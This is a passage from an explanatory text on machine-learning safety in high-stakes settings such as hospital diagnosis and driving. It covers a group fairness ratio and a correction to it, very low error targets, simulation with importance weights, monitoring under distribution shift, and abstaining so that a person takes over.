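The bound uses the formula for I(y) with individual errors in place of expected ones, which gives I(20%) = 0.039 for m independent patients. The same quantity thus measures both how far the population must shift to reach the threshold and how unlikely a group of patients is to reach it by chance. A hospital that can't tolerate two wrong diagnoses among its first ten patients needs an expected error rate far below 20%, or a doctor who checks each diagnosis.

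### A limit on the ratio between groups

Varshney and Alemzadeh also describe a safety factor for fairness, which is the harm to a protected group, defined for instance by race or gender, divided by the harm to everyone else. This ratio must be at most 5/4, a limit that comes from the "four-fifths rule" used in studies of discrimination.

The printed formula compares each group's contribution to the total harm without dividing by the group's size. If the protected group makes up 10% of the population, a model could have an error rate 11 times as high for that group as for everyone else and still pass, since (0.1 × 11)/(0.9 × 1) = 1.22. Dividing each contribution by the group's share of the population gives the comparison of risks that the text describes.

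| Error rate, protected group | Error rate, others | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | Passes |
| 2% | 1% | 2.00 | Fails |
| 12% | 8% | 1.50 | Fails |
| 12% | 9.6% | 1.25 | Passes |

Even after this correction, the ratio doesn't measure the level of harm, so the first model passes even though it harms both groups far more than the second does. A developer can also meet the limit by making the model worse for the unprotected group, as the last two rows show. Because the ratio divides by another group's risk instead of R*, a model can fail the test when the protected group's cases are harder to diagnose, even if it is the best attainable model for each group. An absolute cap on each group's risk prevents a developer from passing with high error rates throughout, and comparing each group's risk with its R* shows whether the gap comes from the model or from the available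 information.

### Restricting use, monitoring and abstaining

Safety engineers tend to set very low absolute limits on error. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports that George Pappas, who chaired a National Academies committee on the subject, contrasted the 95 or 97% accuracy that may satisfy machine-learning researchers with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety-critical systems require. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, said that machine learning has generally focused on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case, particularly in high-risk areas. Pappas added that safety engineers restrict a system's operating domain until the system is safe enough, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

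*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) uses the example of a truck on a motorway. Engineers define where it may drive, then list scenarios such as a car cutting in, the harms that could follow and the acceptable probability of each. For a death, Dietterich gives one in 100 million hours. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence by driving alone would take about 300 million hours without a death. He instead proposes simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur and correcting for this with importance weights. In one runway-detection example, 57% of the simulated cases chosen this way were failures, compared with 0.6% of cases drawn at their normal frequency. The accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the assumed frequencies.

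Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses once the system is in use, because they can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. If a pedestrian jumps clear of a car, the car's log may show a safe distance, so monitoring must also account for what would have happened if the pedestrian hadn't moved. He warns that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new. In one experiment, a network trained on six kinds of image placed many images of four unfamiliar kinds among the familiar ones. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) presents a method that makes no assumption about the kind of shift. However, the method tracks losses, so it needs the true outcomes, which a hospital may learn only after the harm has occurred.

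Abstaining means the model declines to answer and a person takes over. In the worked example, the hospital could send every child with an unclear image to a doctor. The model's error rate on the remaining 85% of patients would be 7.1%, and would not exceed 12% for any mix of those patients. If the best attainable error rate for young children with unclear images is 35%, training over a larger uncertainty set could never bring that group below the 20% limit, and would probably raise errors elsewhere. If the best attainable rate were 10%, better training might solve the problem. Abstaining or restricting use therefore improves safety more than training over a larger set when R* is too high, or when nobody can describe the dangerous cases well enough to put them in the set but a monitor can recognise them.

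The gain depends on the doctors having time for the patients they take over and making fewer errors on them than the model would. At a hospital with the harmful mix found earlier, the doctors would have to see 47% of the children instead of 15%.

The rule for abstaining also has to work after a shift. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that models usually abstain near the boundary between two answers, which makes sense where training data are plentiful. Where data are sparse, distance from the boundary means little, so they recommend sending every rare combination of findings to a person. Experiments with language models in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) show how hard it is to set the threshold. With a target error rate of 5%, one rule let the models answer 50% of cases but exceeded the target in 6 of 27 tests, while another never exceeded it but let them answer only 1.4% of cases.

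Handing over to a person also takes time. Varshney and Alemzadeh say that when decisions take milliseconds, only automatic measures that stop the system in a reasonable way are suitable. If a car's classification of an image is uncertain, the car can slow down and take more pictures. If stopping is itself dangerous and no backup is available, the model has to keep working, so training it over a larger uncertainty set is more useful.
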